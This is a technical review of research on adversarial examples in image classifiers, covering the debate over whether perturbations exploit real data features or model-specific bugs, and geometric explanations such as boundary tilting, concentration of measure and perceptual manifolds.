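Ilyas and colleagues showed that some perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs, which leaves open whether all perturbations do. An attacker might instead exploit a bug, a fault of one trained model that reflects no pattern in the data, such as a quirk learned from a few training images. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments by other researchers on this work, with replies from the original team. Several commentators ran new experiments to find out why the perturbations work.

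### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

An ordinary attack may add real patterns of the target class as it alters the image. If the target is "airplane", it may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to find perturbations without such patterns. He trained one network on CIFAR-10 as the victim, and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. A real pattern should influence all eleven networks, while a bug should influence only the victim. His attack therefore minimises

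$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

where f is the victim, t the target class, y the correct label and f₁ to f₁₀ the other networks. The first term falls as the victim moves towards the wrong label. The second rises if the other ten move away from the correct one.

Nakkiran then tested whether the images fooled a newly trained network that was not used in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, in which a new network trains on perturbed images, each labelled as the class after its true one. The last two columns of the table give that network's accuracy on unaltered test images, first with the correct labels and then with labels shifted by one class.

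| Attack | Fools the victim | Gives a new network the same wrong label | Retrained network, correct labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

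His images fooled the victim almost every time but almost never fooled other networks. A network trained on them learned the visible shapes along with their wrong labels, and learned nothing from the perturbations that helped it recognise the real classes. The low scores on correct labels may be partly due to the second term of the attack, which also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident in the original class, so the perturbations may contain patterns of that class. But those patterns can't be what fools the victim, since they point to the correct label.

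Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result, since their original paper had claimed only that real but fragile patterns cause part of a network's vulnerability. They also thought the experiment strengthened the link between transfer and real patterns. They had already plotted how well networks learn from the relabelled images against how well adversarial examples transfer to those networks, and Nakkiran's data set fell on the same trend line.

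They also rejected the suggestion that ordinary attacks merely leak a little of the target class's patterns. They argued that a network trained with fixed targets would then still rely mostly on the visible shapes, whereas theirs had relied more on the faint patterns. Nakkiran's own figures are mixed. With his L2 attack, the network relied slightly more on the faint patterns (33.2% against 27.3%), but with his L∞ attack it relied more on the shapes (40.4% against 23.7%). Which of the two a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack. Even so, a network that had learned only the shapes would have scored close to zero on the correct labels.

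### Bugs in a data set with no fragile patterns

Nakkiran also built a data set for which a robust classifier is easy to find. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on every pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that only checks whether an image is light or dark withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel.

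Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images of black or white squares, some of them mislabelled, until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01, which is half a percent of the distance between black and white, then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. To reproduce a wrong label on a white image, the network has to answer "black" for that image and "white" for nearly identical ones, so very small changes to an image must be able to change its answer. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks trained on these squares without label noise or overfitting don't become vulnerable.

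The example shows that overfitting alone can make a network fragile, but it doesn't show how much of the fragility of networks trained on photographs comes from overfitting.

### What counts as a non-robust feature

Nakkiran avoided Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature because he considered it vacuous. He argued that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all natural data. One example is the average brightness of an image, with its sign reversed whenever one corner pixel has a value that never occurs in natural images. This feature is as useful as brightness, but an attacker can reverse it by changing that pixel. So even the black and white squares have non-robust features under the formal definition.

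Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for more natural cases among linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. If a is the list of weights and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, the feature is f(x) = a·x/s, and its usefulness under an L2 attack of size ε is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{s}.$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness on natural images. The second is the damage an attacker can do, which is greatest for features that vary little from one image to the next. Goh calculated both terms for the principal components of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs. Components that capture fine detail were less robust than the others but also less useful, and no single component was both useful and fragile.

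Goh could, however, build useful but fragile features by combining components. One way is to add up many weak, fragile features. If 100 independent features, each with bell-curve noise, each identify the class correctly 54% of the time, their sum is right about 84% of the time, and an attacker who can shift all of them slightly can reverse the sum. Goh considered this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other way is to contaminate a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The experiment with fixed targets already rules out these contaminated features as the explanation for its result, but Goh noted that nobody had a definition that excluded them. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition needed more work.

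In a separate comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much small shifts in robust features contribute to the relabelling results. He took ten linear features from a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. These features are simple enough that he could verify their robustness by calculation. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these features.

With random targets, it scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, where guessing would score 10%. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches Ilyas and colleagues' score on Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 score was 63.3%, so robust features may account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. He also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep network could use robust cues that a weighted sum of pixels can't.

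With fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features can't explain the 44% accuracy that a full network reached on that set. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy. The team replied that they had designed the fixed-target set partly to deal with this problem.

### Learning from wrong labels without any attack

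Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the relabelling experiment needs perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which its test accuracy was 63.1%. He then kept only the 18,768 training images that the network misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test set.

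In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise MNIST digits and then had it label Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The labels make no sense to a person, since a dress may be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

Wallace regards both results, and the relabelling experiment, as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels carry information because they came from a trained network. He illustrated this by training a network to memorise 32 random points in a plane, each with a random label. He then perturbed the points until the network misclassified them, and trained a second network on the perturbed points with the first network's wrong labels. The second network gave 23 of the original points their original labels, although those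 labels followed no pattern.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiment works even when the new network has a different design, so it can't be copying the old network's weights. It can copy the features the old network uses, which is what they had proposed. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a new network that learns this association will recognise some real frogs. If the old network's features were useless on new photographs, the new network would do badly on them too. They also pointed to Nakkiran's images, from which a new network learns nothing useful. The old network gives those images the labels in the training set, just as it does with ordinary adversarial examples, so distillation alone doesn't explain why the results differ.

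Wallace's experiment with 32 random points is weaker evidence against Ilyas and colleagues than it looks. Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised, and because the labels were random, neither network could have learned to predict the labels of new points. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, tested their second network on photographs that neither network had seen.

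### Why perturbations resemble the training data

Later theoretical work explains how a perturbation could carry so much information. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assumed that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that, as lists of numbers, no two have much in common. After long training, such a network separates the classes with a flat boundary, and the shortest way to push an input towards the target class t is the perturbation

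$$\eta=\varepsilon\,t\;\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|},$$

where the x's are the training images, the y's their labels, and the λ's positive weights. The perturbation is a blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

Suppose the training set has only one cat, (1, 0), and one dog, (0, 1), with equal weights. The blend is the cat minus the dog, (1, −1). Every perturbation towards "cat" raises the first number and lowers the second, and every one towards "dog" does the reverse. A new network trained on these perturbations could learn which number goes with which animal, even if an attacker added them to random noise. Kumano and colleagues proved that such a network can classify natural data without having seen any.

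When the perturbations are on natural images, both the visible content and the perturbations influence the new network. If the labels are random, the influence of the visible content largely cancels out. For a test image that weakly resembles many training images, the perturbations then have about √N times as much influence as the visible content, where N is the number of training images. With 10,000 images, that is about 100 times as much, ignoring constants. The cancellation can fail for a test image that closely resembles a few training images. It also depends on the labels being random. For the case where every label is wrong, Kumano and colleagues also had to assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features.

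Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the assumption about orthogonal images. They proved that, for any data, a one-step perturbation points along a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder of limited size. Their proof instead requires a very wide hidden layer, in which the number of units grows with the square of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than nine million units before multiplying by any constant factors, although about 100 were enough in their experiments on artificial Gaussian data.

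Both papers prove that, under certain conditions, the new network agrees with the old one on most inputs, but not that the old network was right. A network that had memorised wrong labels would pass those on too, since they would be part of the same weighted sum. The theorems therefore fit Wallace's account just as well as the original one. Kumano and colleagues state that they do not consider whether the patterns are robust.

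### Shortcuts and other ways of learning

In the discussion that Engstrom and colleagues published, Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that non-robust features are a special case of the familiar problem of distribution shift, in which models learn superficial correlations in their training data and fail when the data change. An adversarial example is the worst change an attacker can find within a small limit. As an example of a superficial correlation, Gilmer and Hendrycks cite networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only very fine detail, in images that look plain grey to people.

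If Gilmer and Hendrycks are right, robustness to small perturbations is too narrow a goal. Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling other changes, and they report that it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes, and took the fine-detail networks as support for their own view. But they noted that most researchers had expected sensitivity to noise to disappear as models improved, which would not happen if the sensitivity came from useful patterns.

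In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how superficial these patterns are. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns, so they compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that use unlabelled images. In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

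They used Ilyas and colleagues' method to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training images twice, once from the features of an ordinary network and once from those of an adversarially trained one. They trained a network on each set by each of the four methods, then trained a linear classifier on its activations. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images.

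| Images rebuilt from | Contrastive learning | Worst of the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Non-robust features | 0.433 | 0.307 |

If a method reaches 90% accuracy with the original images, a ratio of 0.307 means about 28%, which is above the 10% expected from guessing but much worse than the robust features allow. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when they shared a design. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

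This result limits the original claim more than it contradicts it. The features are still useful by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because they predict labels for networks trained with labels. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard for usefulness. They also took the non-robust features from a supervised network, so it isn't surprising that these suit supervised learning best. But the result is evidence against the idea that any network that learns from photographs will pick up the same non-robust features.

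Li and colleagues raised a second objection, about robust features. They trained networks in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from a robust supervised network, and the least robust of the four methods withstood only 0.23% of attacks at an L∞ limit of 4/255. They argued that the data can't be the only source of the problem if images with only robust features still produce fragile networks.

One possible answer is that robust and non-robust features are entangled in a network, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued in 2021. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues take this to mean that a network can build a robust feature from many fragile ones. An ordinary network trained on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained one could then use fragile features to recognise the robust shapes. In their test at a perturbation size of 8/255, robust accuracy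 was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network but only 2.0% for the network trained on the rebuilt images. Most of the successful attacks on the second network changed patterns that its sister networks also recognised, which suggests that it had again learned non-robust features.

### Measuring how common bugs are

Crawford and colleagues also turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. For each network they attack, they train four more of the same design from different random starting weights and average the four networks' class probabilities. They then measure how far this average moves when the original image x is replaced by the adversarial image x′, and divide by how far apart it usually places natural images of the two classes:

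$$\text{score}=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between natural images of the two classes}}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If natural cats and dogs are 0.8 apart on average and an attack moves the average by 0.04, the score is 0.05. A score near 1 means the other four networks also respond as if to a different kind of object, so the attack has probably changed a pattern in the data. A score near 0 means their responses barely change, so the attack has probably found a bug.

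To check that the score separates two kinds of adversarial example, Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's retraining experiment. A new network reached 33.4% accuracy after training on ordinary fixed-target examples, but 7.8% after training on examples that don't transfer. They also altered adversarial images with the same random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label. A detector could use this difference to catch many examples that don't transfer, but an attacker could avoid it by using an ordinary attack.

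The next table shows the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. A dash marks a limit that the researchers did not report for that network.

| L∞ limit | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
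| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs by this measure, but almost none of the successful perturbations at 8/255 were. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often require a smaller change than real patterns do, and that ordinary attacks tend to use real patterns once the limit is large enough.

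The table shows only what one standard attack finds, so the 0.2% doesn't mean that bugs are rare at 8/255. Nakkiran's attack, which was designed to find bugs, found one for 98.6% of images at the same limit. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and real patterns are probably the ends of a continuous range. The comparison networks also share a design and a training method, so a fault common to all of them would count as a pattern in the data. Li and colleagues' results suggest that some of what these networks share does come from the way they learn.

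Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its error low even when its weights change slightly, provides better evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues had noticed that bugs lie in sharp pits, where the network gives the attacker's label only within a tiny region around the image. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it left the real patterns as fragile as before. The average L2 change needed to alter them stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was still below 1%.

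Nakkiran built adversarial perturbations that don't exploit predictive patterns, and could do so for nearly any image, so not all perturbations exploit them. The objections don't refute the claim that some do. The best evidence for that claim is still the experiment with fixed targets, because leaked robust features can't explain its result. Li and colleagues' results indicate, however, that these patterns are useful mainly to networks that learn from labels.

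## Does high-dimensional geometry explain why they exist?

Some explanations attribute adversarial examples to what a network has learned, whether real patterns in the data or faults of a single model. Others attribute them to the number of input dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and distances in such a space behave differently from distances in two dimensions. If the number of dimensions alone puts an error close to nearly every image, any classifier will have adversarial examples, whatever it has learned.

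### Small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the complicated, non-linear behaviour of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the opposite is true, and that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who can change each input by ε does the most damage by moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then changes by

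$$\varepsilon\, m\, n .$$

Suppose a linear classifier has n = 3,072 inputs and weights of size m = 0.01, and an attacker can change each input by up to ε = 8/255. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score moves by εmn, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only εm√n, or about 0.017. The matched changes move the score about 55 times as far, although each input changes by the same amount. They will flip the label of an image that scores 0.5 above the boundary, while random changes almost never will.

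This explains how a network can withstand noise and still fail under attack. It also led to the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear. With a limit of 0.25 on MNIST, the method fooled one of Goodfellow and colleagues' deep networks on 89.4% of digits. Training on random noise lowered this only to 86.2%, while training on images produced by the attack lowered it to 17.9%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, however. Many consist of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast gradient sign copy lie on different pieces. A path in the attack direction also crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as refuting the linear explanation, but neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, so the result is stronger evidence against exact linearity than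 against approximate linearity.

### A boundary that runs close to the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of inputs. Doubling the number of similar pixels doubles the change an attack makes to the score, but it also doubles the original score. They trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s on ordinary MNIST digits and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took a change equivalent to about 0.16 per pixel, although the enlarged digits had 51 times as many inputs.

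They also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to give the left half no weight and every pixel on the right equal weight. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half at least mid-grey, which a person would notice.

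Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the data manifold, the thin surface on which natural images lie. A boundary can separate two classes well on that surface and still tilt so far that it passes close to every image. Suppose images have a variance of 1 in one direction and one in a million in another. If a classifier's weight vector turns from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first direction, towards the second, only 0.2% of images change label, because images barely differ in the second direction. But an image that was 0.99 from the boundary is now 0.16 from it.

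If the low-variance direction helps to separate the classes, tilting the boundary improves accuracy, and the direction works much like one of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features. If the tilt only fits quirks of the training images, it is more like a bug, because it makes the classifier fragile for no benefit. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers develop a useless tilt when they have too little of it. Adding regularisation doesn't easily solve the problem in deep networks, since Goodfellow and colleagues report that dropout and other general-purpose methods gave no significant protection. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

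### Concentration of measure

Some geometric results apply to every classifier, linear or not. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the space. Take the cube of all possible images, with values from 0 to 1, and any set that fills half of it. The share of the cube that lies further than an L2 distance of ε from that set is at most

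$$e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is 4.3% at a distance of 1 and less than 0.1% at 1.5. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, but the cube gets much larger as dimensions are added. Two random images of CIFAR-10 size are typically 22.6 apart, and two of ImageNet size are about 158 apart. If a classifier labels less than half of all possible CIFAR-10-sized images "cat", more than 95% of possible images are within a distance of 1 of an image that it labels as something else. A change of 1, spread evenly across an image of that size, shifts each value by less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps.

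Nearly all possible images are noise, so this bound does not directly apply to photographs. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound for the data themselves by using very simple data. The points lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1.0 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The average distance from a point to the nearest error has an upper limit that depends on the error rate but not on the type of classifier.

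A classifier's errors on the inner sphere are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. In 3,072 dimensions, a cap covering a thousandth of the sphere begins only about 0.06 from the equator, and nearly all of the sphere's points are close to the equator. So if the classifier has an error rate of 0.1%, an average point is within about 0.06 of an error, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

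Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made a similar argument about images with random noise. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the distance from the image to the boundary is

$$d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations that leaves a share μ in the tail of a bell curve. For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5.5 from the original, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it. Real networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images came close to this prediction. Given how often the networks failed in noise, their adversarial examples were about as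 close as one would expect.

Gilmer and colleagues say that their results on spheres turn the question of why a classifier is vulnerable to small changes into the question of why it makes any errors at all, and the other results here do the same. They also found that MNIST classifiers could be much more robust at their existing error rates, so geometry wasn't what limited their robustness.

### What happens when images get larger

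Shafahi and colleagues proved that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if each class is spread smoothly enough over the cube of possible images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked whether real images meet this condition. For each class, they measured the volume of a box that contained all the images and was aligned with their principal components. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube, and the classes were even more compact at larger image sizes. The estimate is rough, because each class had only 300 photographs, which the researchers expanded to 30,000 with flips, crops and similar changes. But the theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist for classes anywhere near this compact.

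Compact classes don't guarantee robustness either. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier is possible if the classes are both compact and well separated, but nobody knows how to check the separation for photographs, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned to experiments. They took large images, some of seeds, some of food and some made by ten AI image generators, and shrank them to four sizes. They then trained 192 networks, each on images of one size. The networks used four designs, and each had either no defence, adversarial training, or one of two methods for cleaning an image before classifying it. For each network, they measured how much an attack had to be allowed to change the images to fool it on 90% of those it had classified correctly.

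The table gives this limit for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, first as a change per colour value, in brightness steps, and then as a total L2 distance.

| Images | Steps per value, 64 by 64 pixels | Steps per value, 400 by 400 pixels | L2 distance, 64 by 64 | L2 distance, 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
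| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as images get larger. The change needed per pixel did fall, which is probably what matters most to a viewer, but the total distance rose in all three sets. The larger images have 39 times as many input values. If the total distance had stayed constant, as the bound for the cube would suggest, the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits would suggest no fall at all. The measured fall was between these two predictions, by factors of 2.4 to 4.8.

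The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the number of dimensions, because shrinking the images removes fine detail, and networks may rely on that detail. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the generator and the useful cues are probably faint. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

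They also compared targeted with untargeted attacks. In theory, the extra change needed to reach a wrong label chosen in advance should become negligible as the number of dimensions grows, provided each class keeps a fixed share of the cube. On the seed images, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the squared change of an untargeted one at the smallest size and 2.25 times at the largest. On the AI-generated images, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

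### Convolutional networks with random weights

Other recent theorems make assumptions about the network instead of the data. They apply to untrained networks with random weights and two classes. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that, for any given input, a random convolutional network very probably gives the opposite label to some nearby input. The distance between the two inputs depends on the number of values at each position. With 1,000 values per position, one version of the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that an input with the opposite label lies within about 34% of the original input's length (its L2 distance from zero). A photograph has only three values per position, one for each colour, which is too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. The proof also doesn't show how to find the second input.

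Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a stronger result under stricter conditions. The network must have a fixed number of layers that don't widen much from one to the next, and its units must respond smoothly, which excludes the widely used ReLU unit. The number of values per position must also grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, but photographs always have three colour values per pixel. Under these conditions, a single step along the gradient flips the label with a probability of at least 95%. For most inputs, the step is roughly as long as the input's length divided by the square root of the number of values in the input. For an input with 3,072 values, that is about a fifty-fifth of its length, ignoring constants.

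The proof is close to Goodfellow and colleagues' original idea. Suppose the network's score for an input is at most a, and its slope there is at least C. Daniely and Mehalel show that the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so the network is almost linear over that distance. The slope therefore stays at least 2C/3, and an attacker who moves that far downhill lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign.

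An untrained network has learned no patterns, so its fragility can't come from the data. But the theorems don't prove that the fragility remains after training. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is also convolutional, and after adversarial training it withstands the standard attacks on most CIFAR-10 images.

### On and off the data manifold

One popular explanation is that networks are reliable on the data manifold but fail just outside it, where they have seen no training images. It builds on Feinman and colleagues' picture of perturbations that push images off the manifold. This can't be the whole explanation, because Stutz and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples on the manifold too, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. The errors in Gilmer and colleagues' theorem also lie on the same sphere as the data.

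Leaving the manifold isn't enough to cause an error either. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 5.5, many times further than most attacks do, and a network may still label 99% of the noisy copies correctly. An explanation also has to account for which directions off the manifold lead to errors. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary partly explains this, since the directions it involves are ones in which the data hardly vary.

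### How much of the space a network's classes fill

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs, natural or not, that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They hypothesise that this set extends through nearly the whole space of images, and that every image is therefore close to the perceptual manifold of every class.

To sample the perceptual manifold for "cat", they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", clipping values to the range 0 to 1. They stop once the probability passes 90%, then repeat the process from new noise to collect up to a million images.

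They estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the sampled images along their principal components:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. The other estimate compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away for half of the points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. In high dimensions this method needs an enormous number of samples and underestimates the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

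| Images | Dimensions available | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

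CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that it matched strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", or to a string of meaningless letters. The set of images for the meaningless string had about as many dimensions as the sets for real descriptions, and all the sampled images looked like noise. However, the researchers required a similarity score of 0.6, while natural images score only about 0.3 against a simple description. The set for "a photo of a bedroom" therefore leaves out most ordinary photographs of bedrooms, and describes how CLIP responds to extreme inputs more than how it recognises a bedroom.

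The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to stand for human perception, and photographs are only a small part of what people can recognise. A tiny change to an image in a perceptual manifold leaves the probability above 90%, so the manifold extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions. So does the set of images that people would confidently call a cat, which includes noisy, recoloured and badly drawn cats.

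### Dimension and robust accuracy across 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70% and found this pattern, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. They found the same trend in a smaller group of ImageNet networks.

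The relation is loose, however. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had a participation ratio of 3,016 for "frog", almost the same as the undefended network's average, and 1,397 for "dog". A network can therefore become much more robust while some of its classes still fill nearly the whole space.

Even the most robust networks have perceptual manifolds with many more dimensions than natural images, and most samples from these manifolds still look like noise. The exceptions come from the classes with the fewest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, "horse", "dog" and "deer" had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of their samples were recognisable as those animals. Still, the directions in which the samples varied most overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance.

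Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far the search moved each image from its starting noise. The squared distance was about 600 for the perceptual manifolds with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. This link is partly built into the method, because the dimension and the distance come from the same search. If a network classifies noise as a "cat" after a small change, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from, so the measured dimension is high. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the undefended network's 3,060 may mostly reflect how little the search had to change the noise. The link between dimension and robust accuracy is better evidence, because the accuracy scores come from separate attacks on natural images.

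### The ellipsoid model

To explain why more dimensions should mean shorter distances, Salvatore and colleagues model a perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. They estimate the average squared distance from a random image to it as

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second covers the remaining gap in the directions in which it does. With D = 3,072, the distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions. They report that it falls to about 50 for one that has all 3,072.

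At full dimension, their formula gives about 11, not the reported 50. They draw the radii evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3 and the result is (22.6 − 19.3)². The formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which is a poor approximation when the radii differ so much. Solving for the ellipsoid directly gives about 52, so the reported figure seems to be right for the model and the formula wrong.

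Both figures are too large to explain adversarial examples. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Carlini and Wagner fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network at a mean distance of 0.169, which is about 0.03 when squared. In the model, extra dimensions bring a set closer to a random point, but even an ellipsoid with every dimension available is usually too far away for an attacker to reach.

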